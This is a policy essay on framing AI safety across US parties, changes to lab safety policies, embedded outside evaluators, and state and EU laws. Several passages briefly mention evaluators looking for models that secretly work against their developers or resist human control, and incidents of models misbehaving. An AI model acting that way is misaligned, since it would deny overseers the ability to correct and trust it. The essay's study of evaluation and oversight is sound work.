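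Feinberg and Willer then gave each of 308 people one of three texts. The first described the harm people do to nature and asked readers to protect it. The second described pollution as contamination, with pictures of filthy water and a forest full of rubbish, and asked readers to help clean it up. The third was a history of neckties. Among more conservative participants, those who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than those who read about harm, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals' attitudes hardly differed between the texts, and in the contamination group the usual gap between liberals and conservatives disappeared.

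Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, tested the method on other subjects and in both political directions. The gains below are those of the reframed argument over the usual one, measured on five-point scales.

| Position | Usual argument | Reframed argument | People | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the Affordable Care Act | Health care is a right (fairness) | Lack of insurance leaves more Americans infected and unclean (purity) | 258 | 0.38 among conservatives |
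| High military spending | The military unites the nation and makes it great (loyalty and authority) | The military helps disadvantaged people advance (fairness) | 306 | 0.52 among liberals |
| Same-sex marriage | All citizens deserve equal treatment (fairness) | Same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans (loyalty) | 261 | 0.58 among conservatives |

These are sizeable effects for a page of text, but the "conservatives" were not very conservative. The samples leaned left, and the researchers estimated the effect for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. In the health care study, that person scored about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. The results are therefore better evidence about people near the centre than about committed Republicans.

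Few people argue this way unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, and offered those who wrote persuasively a chance to win $50. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 34% contradicted them. Among conservatives writing for liberals, 8% appealed to liberal values. Reluctance may be part of the reason. PsyPost describes an experiment in which liberals were less willing to share an abortion-rights message that spoke of the sanctity of the family and social order. Conservatives' willingness to share the opposing message barely depended on its moral language. A campaign that appeals to the other side's values can therefore lose some help from its own supporters.

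### When opponents answer

Bernauer and McGrath (2016) reported much less encouraging results in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans, they justified climate policy by the risks it would reduce or by its benefits for the economy, communities or health. The alternative justifications made no consistent difference to participants' support for government policy, willingness to change their own behaviour or willingness to act as environmentally minded citizens. In one experiment, they may have reduced policy support among people who did not consider climate change serious, though that result could have been due to chance.

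Bernauer and McGrath think that years of argument had already hardened their participants' views. Most Americans had heard many claims about the climate before the experiment, so reading one more paragraph did little to change their minds. They also point out that a typical experiment shows people a single frame, whereas voters hear several competing ones.

In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) gave 1,591 paid online respondents one of ten invented news articles. The articles justified action on climate change by economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship or public health, or gave no special justification, and half of them also included a competing message that denied the problem. The four justifications had little or no effect on beliefs about climate change. The denial message reduced belief in climate change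 and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives.

Arguments chosen to win support can lose their effect when opponents answer them. Aklin and Urpelainen tested economic and national-security arguments for clean energy and found that equally strong counter-arguments cancelled them out. *Many voices in the room* reports an American experiment on fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas) in which opposing arguments also cancelled each other out, though not in every combination.

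Suppose a message raises support by four percentage points when people read it alone, and an equally strong reply lowers support by four. The average gain falls to two points if the reply reaches half the audience, and to zero if it reaches everyone. Opponents can also choose their reply after seeing the message, which no experiment with fixed texts can reproduce. A company that calls model testing a security measure should expect someone to call it censorship or a favour to large companies.

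AI may still be easier to reframe than climate change. Bernauer and McGrath expect frames to work better on people who know little about an issue or have mixed feelings about it, and that still describes many voters on AI. That advantage would shrink as the parties repeat their arguments.

### Larger tests

Two very large climate studies appeared in January 2026. The first, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. (Feinberg and Willer were among its many co-authors.) One approach asked people to write about whether America's natural treasures should be kept pure and sacred. Among Republicans, it raised a combined measure of donating and promising to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels by seven percentage points, or 0.23 of a standard deviation. Most other approaches had little effect on them.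 Among participants as a whole, a patriotic message produced the largest increase in the share who wrote to their representatives, from 41% to roughly 47%.

Another of the 17 approaches was to tell people that politicians in both parties supported climate action. It did not come first on any of the main measures.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 people. Six changed several attitudes, by one to four points. The effects varied little by party, which weakens the case for tailoring messages to each side, and none of the ten strategies increased donations. Goldwert's participants often had to write as well as read, which may explain why some of them donated more. It is unclear how long any of these effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants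 again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell.

The premise that the parties have different moral priorities has also weakened. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Matching a message to a person's own top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but guessing that value wrongly backfired among moderates and conservatives. FORRT's page for *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an earlier study of patriotic and other conservative appeals, also lists a failed 2026 replication. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review, is more favourable to fitting appeals to an audience's ideology, but it also reports backfires and cases in which arguments with no moral content worked as well or better.

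Which party sponsors a policy seems to matter more than how the policy is worded. In Van Boven and colleagues' climate experiment, switching the sponsor from one party to the other moved support by about 10 to 12% of the scale. The best of Voelkel's messages moved attitudes by about 4%. The comparison is rough, because the studies asked different questions and the first switched between two opposing labels while the second added a message. But it suggests that careful wording would not protect a safety commitment for long after a president posted against it.

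### Messages about AI

There is less evidence on how each American party responds to AI messages, which is what matters most here. Hoes and Gilardi reported in 2025 on experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. That counters the common complaint that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms, but it doesn't show whether the warnings divide the parties.

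In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 British participants read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index that set the most mobilizing subject, environmental damage, at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The results may not carry over to the United States, and a subject that draws people to a town hall meeting doesn't necessarily lead them to demand model testing.

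The best clue about China is still the contrast between the Reuters/Ipsos and Politico polls. They asked different questions, so they can only suggest that a message about China would divide the parties more than one about safety. A proper experiment would show Republicans and Democrats the same testing rule, randomly vary whether the justification was about security, child protection, jobs, China or extinction, and then show half of each group an opponent's reply.

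In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered a smaller trial that asks people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before they give their views on AI policy. Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people. A sample of that size could reliably detect a difference between identity groups only if it was at least about half a standard deviation, which is twice the effect that Goldwert and colleagues found among Republicans.

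### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's founding plan of November 2023 had included biased outputs and effects on democracy.

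| Subject | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept |
| Models escaping human control | Kept, with a new £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025 |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Expanded, through a criminal misuse team run with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped as a focus |
| Misinformation | No longer a headline subject, but research on political persuasion continued |

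The last row shows how research on a subject can continue under another name. In 2025 researchers from the institute and several universities published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, based on conversations between AI models and nearly 77,000 people. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This finding is about misinformation, though the researchers presented the work as a study of persuasion.

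The same Labour government ran the British institute before and after its name changed. It had a large majority and no apparent wish to close the institute, so the new name can't have saved it from a hostile successor. The government more likely had Washington in mind. Three days before the change, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Dropping that word may have made it easier to cooperate with American officials and companies, but nobody can know what would have happened under the old name. The American centre, which dropped "safety" from its name that June, also kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks.

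The renaming was a loss for bias research. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticized the decision to leave bias out. Other British regulators deal with discrimination, but the renamed institute's particular strength was testing advanced models before release. A defender of the change could reply that a small body works better when it focuses on a few grave dangers, and that ruling on bias or speech would have drawn it into the disputes that damaged content moderation.

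The old word, "safety", was not neutral either. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that discrimination, in policing for example, is not a safety matter for the people it harms. "Security" excludes those people more openly. It also gives officials a ready reason for secrecy, as with the American testing framework of August 2026. On this evidence, the new label narrowed the British institute's work at once, but we can only guess whether it offers any protection until a less friendly government takes over.

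### The dispute among advocates

People who campaign for AI safety disagree about how to keep the parties from dividing over it, or whether to try. Some want advocates to argue about model testing, liability and treaties, which are the point of the campaign, but stay silent on everything else, such as housing, immigration or the Middle East. They also want advocates to recruit spokespeople whom each party already trusts. Bristow and colleagues call such people "surprising validators" and worry that they become scarce once everyone has taken a side. The memo that tied AI warnings to shrimp and veganism supports this advice.

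The memo also shows the limits of self-discipline, because a determined opponent can always find someone in a large movement who has said something unpopular. Advocates also disagree about what counts as a separate cause. Those who fear that AI will concentrate power or entrench discrimination see these as the dangers of AI itself, so a request to drop them sounds like a request to leave the movement.

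Other advocates would keep the whole issue quiet. They think public attention divides the parties, and that Congress does its best bipartisan work on bills few voters have heard of. The limits on HFC refrigerants became law this way, and narrow bills on testing or incident reporting might too.

But AI is no longer obscure, and advocates can't make it obscure again. Low public attention also favours whoever has the most lobbyists, and a safeguard that passed unnoticed may have few defenders when someone attacks it, as happened with the hepatitis B vaccine. Nor does public attention always divide the parties. The Take It Down Act passed almost unanimously with the First Lady campaigning for it.

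A third group would accept a partisan champion. They argue that if attention will split the parties whatever advocates do, one firmly committed party is better than two vaguely sympathetic ones. Democrats are about to control Congress, and the party's left already distrusts the AI companies. Waiting for the parties to agree could waste the only period when a strong law can pass. The Affordable Care Act passed without Republican votes, and most of it remains in force.

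Democrats can't legislate alone while Trump can veto their bills. Some on the left also doubt that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, so they may be unreliable allies on testing advanced models. Relying on Democrats is also the hardest choice to reverse. A bipartisan campaign can turn to one party later, but experiments suggest that a party label is hard to remove once it has stuck. With Republicans such as Josh Hawley still sponsoring AI bills, it seems too early to give up on them, though advocates who expect a disaster within a year or two will see more danger in delay.

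### One promise in three versions

A company that writes a safety policy faces the same choice on a smaller scale. For example, a company might want to promise to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company, test and numbers below are invented.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Moral stance | "No one should be able to use our models to make a biological weapon. We will never release a model that puts humanity at risk in this way." |
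| Security measure | "Before release, we will test whether a model could help terrorists or hostile states develop biological weapons, and we will share the results with national security officials." |
| Engineering specification | "Before release, 200 people without biology training will take the Protocol Planning Test, version 3, half of them using the model and half using only a search engine. If the model group's pass rate is at least 10 percentage points higher, we will hold the model back until new safeguards bring the gap below 5 points in a repeat trial." |

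Anyone can understand the moral version, and it covers dangers that no test has anticipated. It appeals to protecting people, which fits the value that Reinero and colleagues found most liberals and conservatives put first. But "at risk" has no definition, so outsiders could hardly ever prove that the company had broken the promise. The word "humanity" may also remind some readers of the warnings that Trump's allies mock as doomerism. Feinberg and Willer cite earlier research in which language about sacred principles made people more extreme and less willing to compromise. Such language is a poor basis for a promise that will need revising.

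The security version offers officials of both parties something they want. It probably appeals more to them than to voters, because the national-security frame had so little effect in McCright's experiment. The security version leaves out accidents and models that act dangerously without a terrorist's help. Results that go only to security officials may never reach the public, and customers abroad may wonder whose security the company has in mind.

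The engineering version has the fewest words for a politician to attack, and an expert can check whether the company followed it. An expert can also see that it is too weak, a kind of flaw nobody could find in the other two versions. If 20% of the search-engine group pass and the model truly raises that to 30%, groups of 100 give a margin of error of about 12 points either way. In repeated trials, the dangerous model's measured effect would fall below the 10-point threshold about half the time and below 5 points about one time in five. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 570 people in each group.

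Precise wording also has drawbacks. The test will go out of date, developers may train models to do well on it, and somebody still has to decide that 10 points is too dangerous and 9 is not. Few voters would campaign to keep the Protocol Planning Test. Precise targets don't keep politics out either. Biden's power-plant rule set one, and his opponents still called it part of a war on coal.

Companies may be tempted to use all three in turn, with moral language under one president and security language under the next, but the public can compare the versions, which participants in an experiment can't do. Feinberg and Willer suggest that reframing may work partly because readers assume the unnamed author is someone like themselves. But readers know who a large AI company is, and many remember what it said before the election. Meta faced that problem when it loosened its moderation rules just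 before Trump's inauguration.

A company can have a sincere reason to change its wording, such as learning that security officials need different information than customers do. It can answer a charge of insincerity more easily if it changes only the introduction and keeps the test, the threshold and the consequences the same. If it changes the threshold in the same month as the vocabulary, critics will reasonably conclude that it changed its policy to please the new government.

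## Which forms of commitment can an AI lab make hard to undo?

Precise wording makes a broken promise easier to spot, but it doesn't stop a company from deleting the promise. The leading AI labs have rewritten their safety policies many times since 2023, mostly without pressure from a new government. A lab that weakens a promise because a competitor launched a product would probably also weaken it under pressure from a hostile president, so these ordinary revisions are a fair guide to how the policies would fare after an election.

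### Three policies and their revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in much the same way. The company lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models and promises stronger safeguards for any that cross a threshold.

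Anthropic's policy originally went further, committing the company to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. Version 3.0 removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes the company as blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy relies on public risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

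| Company and date | Change | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Added recommended levels of security against theft of its models | Technical |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to other policies | Technical, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar ones | Competitive |
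| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed the range of employees whose theft its security had to stop, eight days before releasing a model that needed that level of security | Practical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation, and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control | Technical |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause | Competitive, and the lack of regulation |

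None of these changes has a clear link to a change of government. The removal of persuasion comes closest to the subjects that made content moderation controversial, but there is no evidence that politics was the reason. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's demands over military use, which suggests it wasn't trying to please the administration. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons is a better candidate for a political link. Google abandoned it two weeks after Trump's inauguration in 2025, citing national security and global competition, though the promise was never part of its safety framework.

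Politics can still affect a company's promise through competition. If the federal government had required every lab to pause under the same conditions, Anthropic would have lost its main reason for dropping the pledge. A new president may therefore be able to undermine a company's promise without attacking it, by releasing the company's rivals from theirs.

### What it costs to break a promise

A company will usually keep a promise as long as breaking it would hurt the company more than help it. Notice periods, contracts and laws make breaking a promise more damaging in different ways, and some of them let someone else decide whether the company can break it.

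| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | Main cost to the company | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold with a notice period | Management, sometimes with the board's approval | Days to months | Criticism and resignations | Anyone who compares versions |
| Board or charter duty | Directors, or shareholders with enough votes | Weeks to months | A fight with directors or a state attorney general | Directors first, the public later |
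| Customer contract | Both parties together, or either one when it expires | Often a year or more | Damages and lost sales | The customer |
| Outside evaluator with a right to publish | The company, at the latest when the term ends | Weeks to months | A critical public statement | Readers of the evaluator's reports |
| Industry standard | The standards body, though any company can stop following it | Years to rewrite, a day to abandon | A lost certificate | Auditors and some customers |
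| Insurance condition | The insurer or the company, at renewal | Up to a year | A higher premium or no cover | The insurer |
| Law | Legislators or a court | Months to years | Fines while it lasts | Regulators and the public |

Publishing revisions is the easiest commitment to make. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog with nine entries, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's website has marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but lists none for version 3.0, probably because the rewrite was too extensive for one to be useful. A notice period would also let staff and critics object before a change took effect. A 90-day period would have prevented Anthropic from relaxing its security rule eight days before a release. But management could abolish the notice period itself after giving notice, so it would do little more than delay changes.

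Board duties are harder to remove, at least on paper. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can choose a majority of the company's directors, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its non-profit foundation could halt the release of a model. That promise is harder to drop than one made in a blog post. But a board's formal authority can fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

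A contract lets someone outside the company enforce a commitment. A bank that buys an AI model could require test results for every new version and claim damages if the lab didn't provide them. But few customers have a reason to care about biological weapons, and a customer can also demand weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did. Insurers have a stronger interest in testing because they pay when something goes wrong. In 2025, however, several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. They would be even less willing to cover a catastrophe that exceeded their capital, which is the kind of harm these frameworks are meant to prevent.

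Industry standards do little on their own, but they make the other forms of commitment more precise. A contract, insurance policy or law can refer to a standard so that people don't have to argue about what counts as an adequate test.

Using several protections helps only if different people control them. Suppose three protections each have a 50% chance of failing under a hostile government. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the same chief executive can cancel all three, the chance is close to 50%.

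### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the widest access to an AI lab of any outside group whose terms are public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), partly because the company can't publish all the evidence behind its safety claims. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

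A Japanese news report gives more of the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR's team doesn't normally see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories they have agreed on in advance, and it has the final say on whether something belongs in one of them. METR can say publicly what access it had and whether it thought the redactions were justified.

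An AI lab's right to redact an outside assessment can greatly limit what the public learns from it. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. According to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

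METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the findings on research speed led to calls for new regulation. Even a heavily redacted report can therefore create problems for the company.

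An evaluator can also get a company to correct its work. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. METR expected the company to revise the public version. A government agency with no staff to read such reports would probably have missed the error.

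Critics doubt that METR could resist Anthropic in a serious dispute. Before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". He also noted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The published terms address some of the concern about censorship but not the concern about revocation. Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it or let it lapse. METR's main protection is that it could tell the public if that happened.

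Funding for evaluators is another weakness. Anthropic would like a pooled fund or the government to pay for them in the long run, and it has set 15 December 2026 as its target for a proposal on government support. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine, but it would also let a new administration stop their work by cutting the budget.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

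Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms.

| Assessor | Work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
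| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
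| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods, so the company can ask for a delay before publication. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

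The two pilots with fixed terms will expire without OpenAI having to cancel them. Transluce's should finish around mid-January 2027 and Apollo's a few months later, both long before the next presidential election. OpenAI and Transluce plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. It will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and can raise concerns with that committee directly. Combining outside assessment with a committee that can halt a release is useful because managers cannot keep evidence from the committee, even if they keep it from the public.

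Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

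OpenAI says the programme is a way to meet its commitments under Trump's September accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that this may be true and welcomes the work, but says the programme falls short of Altman's stronger pledge. That pledge had shrunk within about nine weeks under the same president.

### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Three laws now cover the labs' safety frameworks: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act. The EU law covers AI much more generally but has a section on the most capable models.

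| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish changes, with reasons, within 30 days; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a new state office to oversee developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
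| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. A few months earlier, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word. Under California's SB 53, it was also about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the state's attorney general could take it to court.

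SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but does not set the thresholds in it. A developer can lawfully weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. Almost two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law is therefore good at stopping companies from quietly neglecting their promises but does little to prevent open revisions.

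European law is different because the duty doesn't depend on the company's promise. A developer that deleted its framework would still have to evaluate its models and reduce systemic risks if it wanted to sell them in Europe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that explains in detail how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

The maximum penalties also differ greatly. For a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days. Maximum fines are a poor guide to what regulators will impose, though. And after American officials attacked the EU's fine against X, a company might hope that the US government would help it resist an EU fine over AI.

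### Can Washington override the states?

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. After supporters failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and called for a proposal that Congress could pass.

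The case for a single national rule is reasonable. Developers sell the same model everywhere, and a small company would struggle to follow 50 different laws. California also shouldn't necessarily decide how the rest of the country uses AI. Opponents answer that overriding the states before Congress has passed rules would leave none. That objection has appealed to some Republicans as well as Democrats.

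An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override SB 53, or a judge would have to strike it down.

California's position on SB 53 is stronger than it was on car exhaust, because the law doesn't depend on a federal waiver that Congress could cancel with simple majorities. An ordinary bill to override it would face the Senate's 60-vote threshold. With Democrats about to control both houses, an override is most likely to pass as part of a bargain that includes new federal duties.

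A bargain like that could make a testing rule more or less durable. A federal statute would be very hard to repeal, but the administration would control the agency that enforced it and could leave its posts empty. Each state law is weaker, but the officials who enforce it don't work for the president.

### Binding a company to the wrong thing

A commitment that is hard to undo can leave a lab stuck with a bad test. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A lab that had bound itself in 2024 to testing only finished models would now be focusing on the wrong stage of development.

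The science is also too immature for rigid rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. On this view, publishing the evidence matters more for now than certifying companies.

This is a good argument against freezing a particular test, but a company could leave the test free to change and still bind itself on who examines the results, what they may publish and how much notice it gives of a change. These terms go out of date much more slowly. A company under political pressure would also most like to alter them, because a poor test with published results is easier to criticise than a good one with secret results.

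Laws in Democratic states could also turn AI testing into a Democratic cause. California and New York are the only states in the table above, and Trump's December 2025 order shows that a president may target state AI laws. Voters don't seem to have split by party yet, since most Republicans still want more regulation. A similar law in a Republican state would reduce the risk, as would writing the rules around incidents and fraud, which officials of both parties already investigate. Waiting for Congress might avoid the party label altogether, but the labs' promises would have no legal force in the United States until Congress acted.

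Labs may also bind themselves only where they give up little, and the record gives this objection some support. Anthropic kept the duty to write reports but dropped the duty to stop training, a duty that could have lost it its place among the leading companies. OpenAI admitted evaluators for weeks or months but kept control over whom they could meet. Altman gave up nothing by promising wider access in September, and OpenAI had two months to decide how much of that promise to honour.

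However, companies sometimes make large sacrifices that no promise requires. Cotra notes that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. About half a year earlier, Anthropic had deleted its pledge to pause. It is hard to know whether the companies would have slowed training without frightened staff and heavy press coverage, and a promise is most useful when both are absent.

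### One promise under a new president

Suppose that in 2027 an American lab promises to test every new frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons, let an outside evaluator publish the results, and give 90 days' notice of any change to these commitments. In January 2029 a new president takes office who sees such tests as the other party's project. In this hypothetical, the state and European laws in the table above remain unchanged.

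| Time after the inauguration | Event | What is left of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The president ends the government's testing agreements | The lab still tests every model, with no federal check |
| Month 2 | A rival stops testing, and the lab gives notice that it will test only every second model | The old promise holds for another 90 days |
| Month 5 | The board's safety committee objects but doesn't use its power to halt releases, and the change takes effect | Half the tests |
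| Month 6 | The evaluator's contract runs out, and the lab doesn't renew it | Half the tests, with no independent report |
| Month 8 | California's attorney general investigates and finds that the lab published the change and its reasons on time | The same, because the lab has broken no law |
| Month 10 | A hospital group refuses to renew its contract without test results | Tests on any model the hospitals use, with results for them alone |
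| Month 14 | The European Commission asks how the lab evaluated a new model it had skipped | Tests on every model sold in Europe, with the results going to officials |

The lab would again test nearly all its models, since it would rarely build one it couldn't sell in Europe. But the public would learn much less than before. American voters couldn't tell from the outside whether the tests were any good, and a later president who wanted to restore the old system would have to find a new evaluator and negotiate access from scratch.

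The notice period gave three months' warning, which mattered only if somebody used the time. In this version the committee objected and then gave way, as directors often do when the chief executive and the investors agree. The committee might have stopped the change in month 5 if any reduction in testing had needed its approval and the chief executive had been unable to replace its members.

The evaluator's contract would have been the easiest part to improve. If the lab had signed a four-year contract in 2027 and paid the fees in advance to an independent fund, the contract would have run until 2031. Management could still have locked the evaluators out in 2029, but only by breaking the contract, with the evaluators free to publish the reason.
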